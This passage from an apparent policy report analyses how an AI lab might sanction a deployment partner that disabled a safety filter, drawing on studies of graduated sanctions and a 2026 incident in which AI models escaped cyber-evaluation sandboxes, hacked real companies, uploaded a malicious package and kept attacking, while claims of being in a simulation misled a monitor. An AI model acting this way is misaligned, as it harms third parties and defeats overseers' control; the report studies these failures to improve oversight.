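This is decent evidence that graduated sanctions are associated with success, but weak evidence on whether graduated steps work better than an immediate cutoff. The 16 communities in the bottom row lacked graduated sanctions, but they may have expelled people for a first offence, charged everybody the same fine, or never punished anyone. Causation may also run the other way, since a community that already gets on well may find it easier to be lenient. Cox and colleagues mention a similar puzzle in 95 Indian forests, where having guards was associated with worse forest, apparently because villagers hired guards once the forest was in poor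 condition.

Monitoring was much more closely associated with success than graduated sanctions were. Where the people who watched for violations were users themselves or answered to the users, 27 of 28 communities succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 elsewhere. Graduated sanctions had only the eighth-strongest association with success among the eleven conditions that Cox and colleagues tested. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well.

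A longer historical record makes graduated sanctions look even less necessary. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) studied the rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried a formal sanction. The share of graduated sanctions was 7 per cent in the Dutch records, 1 per cent in the Spanish and almost zero in the English. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who helped make the rules needed less punishment to follow them. Their sample includes only commons that lasted, so it can't show whether graduated sanctions make commons more likely to last. The archives also don't record informal sanctions, such as a neighbour's anger.

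Dutch commons used graduated sanctions partly for urgent dangers. In Coevorden, the common with the most graduated sanctions, a quarter of them concerned unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches, all of which could quickly ruin crops or spread disease. Under a rule recorded there in 1617, anyone who put unbranded animals on the common paid a fine of one daalder. If he ignored a further warning for eight days, he paid another, and after a third warning he forfeited the animals. This whole process could take only a few weeks. From 1704, another common, Raalterwoold, fined officials who failed to report illegal grazing on its marshes four times what the offender owed.

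Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, ran a laboratory experiment that held other conditions constant, which is not possible with these records. Participants shared a resource in a game and could sanction one another. The experiment compared graduated sanctions, whose severity depended on how often a player had offended before, with strict sanctions. It also compared sanctions that the players chose with sanctions imposed on them. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term. The results only partly supported letting players choose.

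The experiment is the most direct support for graduated sanctions. But its players were equals who punished each other, while a lab alone decides whether Tarnbrook keeps the model. The advantage of graduated sanctions also took time to appear.

### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence that people may treat a small penalty as a price comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay with them. For four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. Then six centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, around three dollars, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing.

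Over the following weeks, lateness rose to roughly twice its earlier level at the six centres but did not rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended a few weeks later.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, and less guilty once they were paying. Or they may not have known, before the fine, whether the centre would respond to repeated lateness with something more serious, such as asking them to take their child elsewhere, and then inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced.

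The two explanations have different implications for an enforcer. If the fine displaced guilt, any small payment may do damage, even as the first step of a long scale. If the fine revealed how mild the centre was, a small penalty does harm only when no harsher one can follow. The Haifa fine never rose with repetition and carried no threat of exclusion, so the study tested a small flat penalty, not a graduated response. A lab whose only response to a missing required filter is a flat daily fee is copying the Haifa fine rather closely. A restriction that withdraws the risky feature is harder to treat as a price, because the partner can't pay to keep the feature.

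The finding also comes from only ten centres in one city over twenty weeks, and the fine was less than a babysitter would have charged for an hour. It shows that a small fine can backfire, but it isn't enough evidence to conclude that small fines usually do.

### Swift and certain sanctions in Hawaii

Probation in Honolulu used to resemble an all-or-nothing response. A person on probation could fail drug tests and miss appointments many times with no consequence, until the probation officer asked a judge to revoke probation, which could mean years in prison. In 2004 a judge, Steven Alm, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) to change this. He warned each person in open court that every violation would bring a short stay in jail. Officers tested people often and at random. Anyone who failed a test went before the judge within days and typically spent a few days in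 jail, or longer for repeated violations.

In 2009, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported a randomised trial of HOPE with 493 people. Over a year, police arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for a new crime, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 72 per cent fewer drug tests, missed 61 per cent fewer appointments, and were 53 per cent less likely to have their probation revoked. Similar programmes spread to at least 28 American states.

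Two federal agencies then paid for a much larger test. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,500 people to a version of HOPE or to ordinary probation at four sites, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), they reported no significant reduction in arrests overall, though drug-related arrests fell. They judged that the sites had run the programme well, but Alm disputed that the sites had reproduced what he did in Honolulu.

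Neither the Hawaiian trial nor its replication varied certainty while keeping severity the same, so neither can show which matters more, though many people had taken the Hawaiian trial as proof that certainty does. HOPE raised the chance of detection and the chance of a response, cut the delay and lowered the penalty, all at once, and a respected judge delivered the warning in person. The replication does show that quick, certain and modest sanctions don't reliably produce large effects when other people run them elsewhere.

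One possible explanation for the difference is that ordinary probation in Honolulu was unusually lax. Almost any consistent enforcement would then have looked impressive by comparison, and the mainland sites may have had less room to improve. This is a guess, but if it is right, an AI lab that starts responding to every violation after ignoring them for years may see a large effect that a lab that already enforced its rules more consistently would not.

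### Gap's factories

The closest evidence on a company sanctioning its business partners comes from the clothing industry. Gap Inc. buys from factories it does not own, most of them in countries such as China, India and Vietnam. Auditors visit each factory about once a year and look for more than 700 kinds of violation, from missing first-aid supplies to unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. A formula turns their findings into a score, and a factory fails if its score is below a fixed threshold.

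Until the middle of 2016, a factory that failed an audit got a corrective plan, closer follow-up and technical help, and very rarely lost Gap's business. After that, Gap still gave the same help, but its buying staff also warned the factory that it could lose its orders unless it passed later audits. Managers described an informal two-strikes rule that normally gave a factory one more audit to pass. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*, Gap dropped more than 40 per cent of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018.

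Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, used audits of 1,366 factories in 33 countries to measure the effect of a failing grade. They compared factories that barely failed with factories that barely passed. Bad factories differ from good ones in many ways, but near the threshold the grade depends largely on luck, such as whether a power cut the week before forced extra overtime or a worker left a box in front of an exit that morning. If the factories that barely failed then do better at the next audit than those that barely passed, the failing grade is probably the reason.

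| Period | What a failing grade brought | Effect on the next score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Help | −1.2 | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Help | −2.2 | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Help and a threat to end the business | +11.6 | 2.8 to 20.4 |

Failing an audit made no measurable difference while help was the only consequence. After the threat was added, a factory that had barely failed was 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit.

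Gap changed its scoring system in 2015, so the first row uses a different scale from the other two. The middle row's interval is wide enough to include an improvement of 11.6 points, so the claim that help alone did nothing rests mainly on the years from 2010 to 2014. Other things may also have changed between the periods. Amengual and Distelhorst looked for other explanations by interviewing 22 Gap managers and running further analyses without Bangladesh, where a deadly building collapse in 2013 had led to new safety schemes. They found none that fitted the results.

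They also checked whether Gap's auditors had graded generously. Better Work, a programme run by two international agencies, audits some of the same factories without notice, and its staff generally don't know the details of Gap's ratings. Its audits showed the same pattern, with no effect before the threat and an improvement of about 29 points after it. But that estimate used only 38 audits, and the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 53 points. Barely failing did not raise a factory's chance of losing Gap's business before its next audit, so the result did not come from Gap dropping the worst factories after one failure.

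A failing grade raised scores by about 26 points at factories that had supplied Gap for six years or more, but by only about 4 points at those with shorter relationships, which is not statistically different from zero. In the published version of the study, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2025) also found that factories improved more when they faced stiff competition from other suppliers. Both findings fit the idea that a threat works when the partner has something to lose and the enforcer can replace it.

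Factories that failed an audit still had many violations at the next one, though the average fell from 21.6 to 16.3. The most serious violations fell by a larger proportion, from 0.8 per factory to 0.2. Amengual and Distelhorst expected most suppliers to stop improving once they had passed and no longer faced the threat.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Warnings and help failed when no penalty backed them, as supporters of cutoff would predict. But the scheme that worked was graduated, starting with a warning and help and reserving termination for factories that failed again, much as the enforcement pyramid recommends. Gap never tried terminating factories after a single failed audit, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better.

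Before 2016, Gap's buyers had little to do with labour standards, and a factory could reasonably conclude that the standards were a formality. Gap made the threat believable by having senior buying managers, who decided which factories got orders, attend the meetings with factories that had failed. The lab would do well to copy this by having its head of sales, who has most reason to keep Tarnbrook's account, tell Tarnbrook in person that it may lose the model.

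At another retailer, the buyers undid some of this work. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) matched audit results with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment seller with a strong reputation on labour conditions. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped some that did badly. But factories that improved got no more orders than before, and those that got worse, if anything, got more. The retailer had the lowest and highest steps of a graduated response, but between them its orders worked against its labour standards. A lab would do the same if its safety staff sent Tarnbrook a warning in the week that its sales staff raised Tarnbrook's usage limit.

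### How far the results carry over to AI partners

None of these studies took place among AI labs, their funders or their partners. A trial comparing graduated responses with immediate cutoff would be hard to run on the partners that matter most, because a lab probably has only a handful with access to anything really dangerous. If a fifth of partners committed a serious violation each year under one approach and a tenth under the other, researchers would need about 200 partners in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A lab may have thousands of small customers, so it could test the two approaches on minor matters such as late compliance reports.

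The Gap result applies best to a small deployer whose product depends on one lab's model. Gap often bought more than a third of a factory's output and could turn to hundreds of others. Tarnbrook is in roughly the factory's position if it can't easily change models, but in a much stronger one if a rival lab would quickly take it on. Factories with less to lose barely responded to Gap's threat, and a partner that the enforcer can't replace has even less reason to respond.

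AI partners are also harder to inspect. An auditor can see a blocked fire exit, and farmers on an irrigation canal can see who is taking water out of turn, but the lab cannot see Tarnbrook's filter. Even Gap's audits were poor at detecting some violations, such as interference with trade unions, and Gap kept its scoring formula confidential to discourage gaming. An organisation full of engineers will be better than a clothing factory at working out what an inspection measures and fixing only that. So if a lab copied Gap's scheme, its partners' audit results might improve more than their safety. The evidence from the commons suggests spending on good monitors before deciding the exact number of steps.

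The other results are harder to apply to AI deployment. Farmers who share a pasture have to live with each other for decades and help write the rules, while most deployers accept the lab's terms. People on probation were often struggling with addiction. A company with a compliance department may respond more readily to incentives than they did, or it may hire better lawyers instead. The day-care finding probably applies more to partners that act partly out of conviction, such as a foundation-funded research group, than to a firm like Tarnbrook that already treated the matter as business.

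The biggest difference between these cases and AI deployment is how much harm a first offence can do. Late parents kept a teacher at work into the evening, and an extra sheep ate some grass. Gap's factories were closer to AI deployment, because people die behind blocked fire exits. Gap accepted that risk when it gave a factory that failed its audit six months or a year to pass the next one. If a single violation could help somebody make a weapon, none of these results justifies leaving the partner's access in place to see whether it commits another.

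## Establishing what happened and how serious it is

Gap could threaten a factory because an auditor had already inspected it and given it a score. A lab that receives a screenshot of a dangerous answer has much weaker evidence. The customer may have altered the screenshot, or Tarnbrook's filter may have been running and missed the answer. The lab has to choose its first response before it knows what happened.

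### From a signal to a finding

The lab will know from its own records within an hour or so whether its model wrote the answer in the screenshot, but it needs evidence from Tarnbrook to find out about the filter.

Some of that evidence may disappear quickly. Many systems delete old logs automatically, and an engineer who hurries to switch the filter back on may overwrite the file that shows when somebody switched it off. The lab should therefore copy its own records before contacting Tarnbrook, then ask Tarnbrook to keep everything. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* considers a testing vendor that discovers three months later that it set up a test wrongly, and needs to know which customers' runs used the faulty setup. It recommends that every test leave a "receipt", much as software teams record which version they released, with what settings and on whose approval.

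Meanwhile the lab may need an interim measure, which is worth taking if the chance of a violation, multiplied by the harm the measure would prevent, exceeds the harm the measure would do. Suppose that an unfiltered assistant does 20 units of harm a day, that screening Tarnbrook's traffic does 1 unit a day by slowing answers, and that a suspension does 12. If both measures would completely stop the harm from the assistant, screening is worthwhile once the chance of a violation exceeds 5 per cent. If the lab could not screen, a suspension would be worthwhile only above 60 per cent. A single unverified screenshot may therefore be enough evidence for screening but far too little for a suspension.

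The lab then tells Tarnbrook what it has found, which term it thinks Tarnbrook has broken, what the lab has done in the meantime and when it expects an answer. The answer may change the lab's assessment, for example by showing that the filter was off for only one group of customers or that a contractor switched it off without permission. Even if it doesn't, the lab learns how cooperative Tarnbrook is, because a partner that sends its logs the same evening is easier to work with than one that sends a letter from its lawyer.

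Only then can the lab decide who was at fault and how serious the violation was. Preferably, the people who manage Tarnbrook's account should not be the ones who grade it. If they know that the lab needs to keep Tarnbrook, they will be tempted to find the violation minor.

### Where the fault can lie

Four parties could be responsible for the answer in the screenshot. Tarnbrook is at fault if its engineers switched the filter off. If the filter was working and a customer got past it by splitting a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones, Tarnbrook shares the blame only if it ignored signs of what the customer was doing. The fault could also lie with the model, which may have responded to a farmer's ordinary question about pesticides with a recipe that the farmer didn't ask for, in a form that no reasonable filter would recognise. Or the lab may have caused the problem, for instance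 by changing the format of the model's answers in an update so that the filter could no longer read them.

Punishing Tarnbrook would help only in the first case. In the last case, the filters of the lab's other deployers have also stopped working, and punishing Tarnbrook would not fix them.

Several parties can be at fault at once. For each one, the lab can ask whether the harm would have happened if that party had acted differently, and whether anyone could reasonably have expected that party to do so. The second question can be hard to answer, especially when one of the parties is a model, as a case from 2026 shows.

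### The Irregular case

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests unreleased AI models for several large labs. Some of its tests are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The tests run without the released versions' safeguards because the labs want to know what the models can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how some of its Claude models broke into real companies during these exercises.

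Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and attacked it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In a third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the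 target was real.

Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, as soon as it saw transcripts suggesting Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified the three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

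The halt was an interim measure, since Anthropic stopped the hazard before anybody knew whose mistake it was. It stopped its evaluations everywhere, including with testers that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic was slower to notify Irregular. Irregular was also testing other labs' models, and it told OpenAI about the problem only on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). If the company was still running the faulty exercise for anyone over that weekend, calling Irregular on Friday would have done more good than sending a complete file on Monday.

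Detection was by far the slowest step. In a letter to Anthropic, the American congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that the earliest of the three incidents, in April, went unnoticed for roughly three months, and asked whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling works badly for events this rare. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1 per cent would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and a 10 per cent sample slightly less than an even chance. By contrast, when models went out of bounds in a test that started on 25 July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, AISI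 contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Anthropic's first count of incidents was also too low. In August, while preparing transcripts for an independent review by the evaluation organisation METR, it found a set that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

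### Who was to blame

In July, Anthropic divided the responsibility fairly evenly. Both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests and read more of the transcripts. Anthropic's instructions had also set no limits on where the models could look. It said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended), because the models had believed their whole environment was simulated.

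Anthropic later retracted much of this defence of the models. On 31 August, it faulted their behaviour for motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

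The July account reflected well on the research model because it had stopped by itself. But when the researchers restarted it, it continued the attack most of the time. An investigator who relied only on the original run would have credited the model with restraint it usually lacked. AI Investigations, a website with guides to investigating AI incidents, advises treating a model's answers as artifacts instead of testimony, and the results of reruns as rates instead of facts. Automated investigators can also accept a model's claims too readily. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong.

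Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to a human oversight and says internet access was on by mistake. It adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and that clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular disabled the exercise, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties heard about the incident. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that in November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure.

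Irregular also maintains that the problem came from a single scenario and that the labs' disclosures do not describe separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. If only one scenario was faulty, deleting it solves the problem, but if many shared the same open connection, somebody has to check them all. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents one, and complained that outsiders could not test any of Irregular's claims. Irregular's post gives no total number of incidents and no dates for the promised improvements.

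The other labs described the same vendor's error differently. On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular replied that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations with testing partners unacceptable when the stakes were this high.

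Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, although Irregular had told the labs in late July. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with credentials it found in public repositories. Google stressed that the model had stopped in all three cases and that the companies had been told. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

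Meta blames the vendor, while Google comes close to saying that nobody was at fault. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, mostly agrees with Meta, arguing that one badly configured test environment is a matter of supplier management. That correctly accounts for how the models got online, but not for why Mythos 5 kept going. Anthropic's reruns suggest that with a better vendor, the model would still have had this fault, but it would have stayed hidden.

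### What changed before testing resumed

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of practices, and adopted the same practices itself.

Testers now run cyber evaluations by default in a sealed environment whose only outside connection goes to the model, and they verify the seal before each evaluation. Beforehand, they have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They also check that the exercise can be solved, since a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. The instructions must state what is out of bounds as an order. For example, the wording should be "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which becomes false and may mislead the model if somebody leaves a connection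 open. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar sequence after the institute's own incident. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the tests. It resumed most of the paused evaluations around 1 October.

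Anthropic and OpenAI both said they looked forward to further work with Irregular, and neither mentioned a penalty. This is defensible, because Anthropic needed Irregular's help to establish what had happened, and ending the relationship on 24 July would have put that help at risk. But it leaves other vendors with little to fear from a rushed setup beyond a month of lost work and some bad press.

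### A grid for grading violations

An enforcer that grades many violations needs a way to treat similar cases alike. The grid below covers the considerations that most often matter. The boundaries between levels are a matter of judgement, and an enforcer should adjust them to its own risks.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | None found | Limited harm to a few parties | Grave or widespread harm |
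| Possible harm | Small losses | Serious losses | Deaths or large-scale damage |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo | Partly possible to undo | Impossible to undo |
| Intent | Honest mistake | Carelessness | Deliberate choice |
| Duration | Under a week | Up to three months | Longer |
| Record | No earlier violation | One, since repaired | Several, or the same one again |
| Concealment | None | Slow or incomplete answers | False statements or destroyed records |
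| Self-report and repair | Reported unprompted and repaired | Repaired promptly once found | Neither |

The grades for Irregular are based on what the companies have published, while those for Tarnbrook are based on the assumption that it falsely reported in its monthly statements that the filter was running.

| | Irregular's test environment | Tarnbrook's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Medium: models stole credentials and deleted some records | Low: nobody has found any |
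| Possible harm | High: hacking models loose on the internet | High: instructions for a poison |
| Reversibility | Medium: owners can change passwords but can't recall copied data | High: a customer can't unlearn a recipe |
| Intent | Medium: carelessness under time pressure | High: engineers chose to switch it off |
| Duration | High: January to July | Medium: eleven weeks |
| Record | Low: no earlier violation known | Low: no earlier violation known |
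| Concealment | Medium: told its clients, but gave the public no full count | High: false statements every month |
| Self-report and repair | Medium: repaired it after Anthropic raised it | High: the filter is still off |

Irregular's error did more known harm and lasted longer, but Tarnbrook's violation is more serious. A lab can expect Irregular to follow a stricter procedure, but it can't expect much from giving Tarnbrook another one, because Tarnbrook already had a procedure and lied about it.

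The rows are more useful for making separate decisions than for producing a total score, in which a clean record would cancel out a false statement. Possible harm and reversibility determine how fast the lab must act, and Irregular and Tarnbrook are similar enough on both that each needs an interim measure on the first day. Intent, record and concealment matter more for how severe the sanction should be and whether the relationship can continue.

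Actual harm is the hardest row to weigh because so much of it depends on luck. Irregular made the same error for Google as for Anthropic. Gemini stopped after getting in, according to Google, while Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Grading by actual harm would therefore treat the same error as much worse in Anthropic's case. This is a reason to grade a partner mainly on the harm it risked. However, people can imagine almost any AI violation leading to catastrophe, and rating every case "high" doesn't help anyone choose a response. Graders should therefore have to describe specifically how the violation could lead to the harm, and say which steps someone has already shown to be possible.

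An enforcer can test its grid with little effort by having two people separately grade the same past cases. If they often disagree by a whole level, the levels are too vague.

### Leniency for partners that report themselves

The lab can't see into Tarnbrook's servers, so it wants Tarnbrook to report its own violations. A *safe harbour* is an advance promise that a partner which reports and repairs a violation will face a reduced sanction or none.

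In the earlier example, a partner that keeps quiet expects to lose *p* × *q* × *L*, which is 3 units under binding termination with a 0.15 chance of detection. If it loses *R* by reporting, it will report only when *R* is below 3, so the enforcer has to cut the 20-unit loss from termination by at least 17 units for partners that report. *R* can be considerable even without a sanction. Anthropic published its incidents in July and had demands from Congress by 10 August. Google waited about seven weeks longer and avoided questions for that time. These were public disclosures, but a partner deciding whether to tell its lab faces much the same choice.

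The main objection is that partners can game the promise. Suppose switching off the filter is worth 2 to Tarnbrook and reporting it costs 1. Tarnbrook can switch the filter off, take the gain, confess and come out ahead. To prevent this, *R* must also be larger than the gain *G*. A safe harbour therefore encourages reports without encouraging deliberate violations only if

*G* < *R* < *p* × *q* × *L*

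In the example, *R* has to lie between 2 and 3. If the sanction is the restriction, *L* is 6, the upper limit falls to 0.9, and no value of *R* works. A safe harbour for deliberate violations can therefore improve a sanction that already deters, but it can't replace one. The enforcer can safely forgive honest mistakes altogether, because the partner gained little or nothing from them. An enforcer that can't tell honest mistakes from deliberate violations can at least recover whatever the partner gained, for instance by charging Tarnbrook for the business it won while its product was faster.

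Partners can also wait to report until they are about to be caught. By then *p* is close to 1 and leniency gains the enforcer nothing, so an enforcer will want to deny leniency for reports that come after its inquiry has begun. It should do so only once it has evidence about the particular partner. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He may be right, but if leniency ended as soon as another company's case reached the news, everyone else would lose a reason to look for the same fault when looking was most useful.

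A partner may also confess to a small violation to hide a larger one. The enforcer can make leniency depend on a complete report, but Anthropic's missed fourth incident shows that an incomplete report may be honest. The enforcer should remain lenient if the partner corrects an omission as soon as it finds it, but not if the partner knew of the omission from the start.

### When the enforcer is wrong

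Suppose a lab has 2,000 deployers, and 1 per cent of them have switched off a required filter. Its monitoring software flags 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, which comes to 18 violators and about 40 compliant deployers. If the software suspended accounts automatically, more than two thirds of the suspensions would be mistakes, even though it classifies about 98 per cent of deployers correctly.

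A second check can clear most of the innocent deployers that the software flags. If the lab sends some forbidden questions to each flagged deployer's product, and this test is as accurate as the software, about 16 violators and one innocent deployer remain flagged. This assumes that the two checks don't make the same mistakes. The second check takes perhaps a day, and the lab can screen the traffic in the meantime. Waiting a day may be riskier when the software is looking for account hijackers, as it was when Google locked a developer's account by mistake. Even then, the person locked out needs a fast way to reach someone who can restore access.

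Appeals catch some of the remaining mistakes. Companies sometimes report how many bans they reverse on appeal, but the share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of bans that were wrong. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts, 500 of them by mistake. Of those 500 customers, 200 appeal and 150 get their accounts back. Of the 9,500 customers whose accounts the company rightly closed, 300 appeal and 10 succeed. In total, 32% of appeals succeed, although only 5% of the bans were wrong.

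| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of appeals upheld | 160 of 500 | 32% |
| Reversals as a share of closures | 160 of 10,000 | 1.6% |
| True error rate | 500 of 10,000 | 5% |

The share of appeals upheld is much higher than the error rate here because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. It could just as easily be too low. If spammers sent in another 2,000 hopeless appeals, it would drop to 6.4 per cent, even though the company had made just as many mistakes. Reversals as a share of closures are too low because most of the wrongly banned customers never appealed, and the reviewers turned down a quarter of those who did. A small business that depends on its account may open one with a competitor instead of appealing.

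To find its real error rate, the company has to pick closures at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have new reviewers examine them without knowing the first decision. With a sample of 400 closures and a true error rate of 5 per cent, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of the true rate. The reviewers must also have better evidence than the original decision relied on, or they will repeat its mistakes.

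A lab with a few dozen large partners will never have enough cases for such statistics. It can still have someone who took no part in the first decision hear the appeal, and set a shorter deadline for the appeal when the measure does the partner more harm. If the lab screens Tarnbrook's traffic by mistake for a month, the hospitals get slower answers, but if it suspends Tarnbrook for that long, many of the 3,000 customers will have gone elsewhere before the lab corrects the mistake.

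## Restrictions that stop short of suspension

If the lab confirms that Tarnbrook switched off the filter but wants the hospital pharmacies to keep their assistant, it has to decide how much of Tarnbrook's access to take away. The measures below run roughly from mild to severe, and the last column gives a rough estimate of how long each would take to undo.

| Measure | Harm it stops | Cost to Tarnbrook | How it can fail | Time to undo |
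|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required repair | Whatever the safeguard would have caught | Engineers' time, a slower product | Tarnbrook reports a repair it hasn't made | Nothing to undo |
| Extra logging or review | None directly | Its customers' privacy | Nobody reads the logs | Minutes, though copies remain |
| Removal of particular users | Misuse by those users | A few subscriptions | They return under new names | Minutes |
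| Lower rate limit | Harm that needs many answers | Lost business at busy times | One answer is enough | Minutes |
| Loss of a feature or tool | Harm that needs the feature | Any product built on it | Users find a way round | Minutes to days |
| Return to a less capable model | Harm beyond the older model's abilities | Worse answers, new testing | The older model can do the same harm | Days, for more testing |
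| No access to new models | Harm that only future models could do | Little at first, more each year | The present hazard continues | Minutes |
| Shutdown of one project or region | All harm from that project | All its revenue | Tarnbrook reroutes the traffic | Minutes, but lost customers may stay away |

When the lab demands a repair, it needs a way to check that the repair was made. Suppose Tarnbrook restores the filter but leaves it off for a tenth of its traffic. If the lab poses as a customer and sends 20 forbidden questions, and the model itself refuses none of them, the lab has about an 88 per cent chance of receiving at least one unfiltered answer. Extra logging also makes detection more likely, but it lets strangers at the lab read what hospital staff have typed.

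Removing particular users is the most precise measure, but the lab may be unable to do it. All 3,000 customers reach the model through Tarnbrook's key, so the lab can't tell them apart unless Tarnbrook labels each customer's questions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can identify its own paying customers fairly easily, but may need identity checks and data sharing to identify the people who use those customers' applications.

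A lower rate limit reduces harm that depends on volume. If a propaganda network wants to produce 100,000 posts a day and the cap allows 10,000, the cap prevents 90 per cent of them. It does little to stop someone from getting a poison recipe, which takes one question. It may even worsen the mix of users, because a pharmacist who gets an error message will probably look in a book, while somebody who badly wants the recipe will try again tomorrow.

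The lab can also stop the model from browsing the web, running code or answering questions about certain subjects. Some restrictions do more damage than they appear to. For example, if the lab shortens the amount of text the model can take in at once, any prompt over the new limit stops working in the partner's software. Returning to an older model helps only if that model lacks the dangerous ability, and an older model may be easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues imagine an emergency in which a developer shuts down its model and refuses to bring back earlier ones until it has tested them for the same fault.

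Withholding new models does not turn a disabled filter back on. The penalty grows over time, because Tarnbrook would hardly notice it in the first month but would fall behind once its competitors had upgraded twice. The threat is credible because the lab gives up little revenue at first, and OpenAI has withheld new models from Cursor, a maker of coding software. But labs also retire old models, and when the lab retires the one Tarnbrook uses, the restriction becomes a termination, perhaps without anybody having decided on one.

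Shutting down one project works only if the partner keeps its projects apart. If the lab disables the key for Tarnbrook's farm product, a Tarnbrook engineer can send the farmers' questions through the hospitals' key the same afternoon. The lab can make this harder by capping traffic on the hospitals' key at its usual level.

How the restrictions in the table rank by severity depends on the partner. A cap of 10,000 questions a day doesn't affect a deployer that sends 8,000, but it could ruin one that sends 200,000 and would much rather stop serving a region. The lab has to know how the partner's product works before it can judge whether a measure is mild.

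### The deployment-corrections framework

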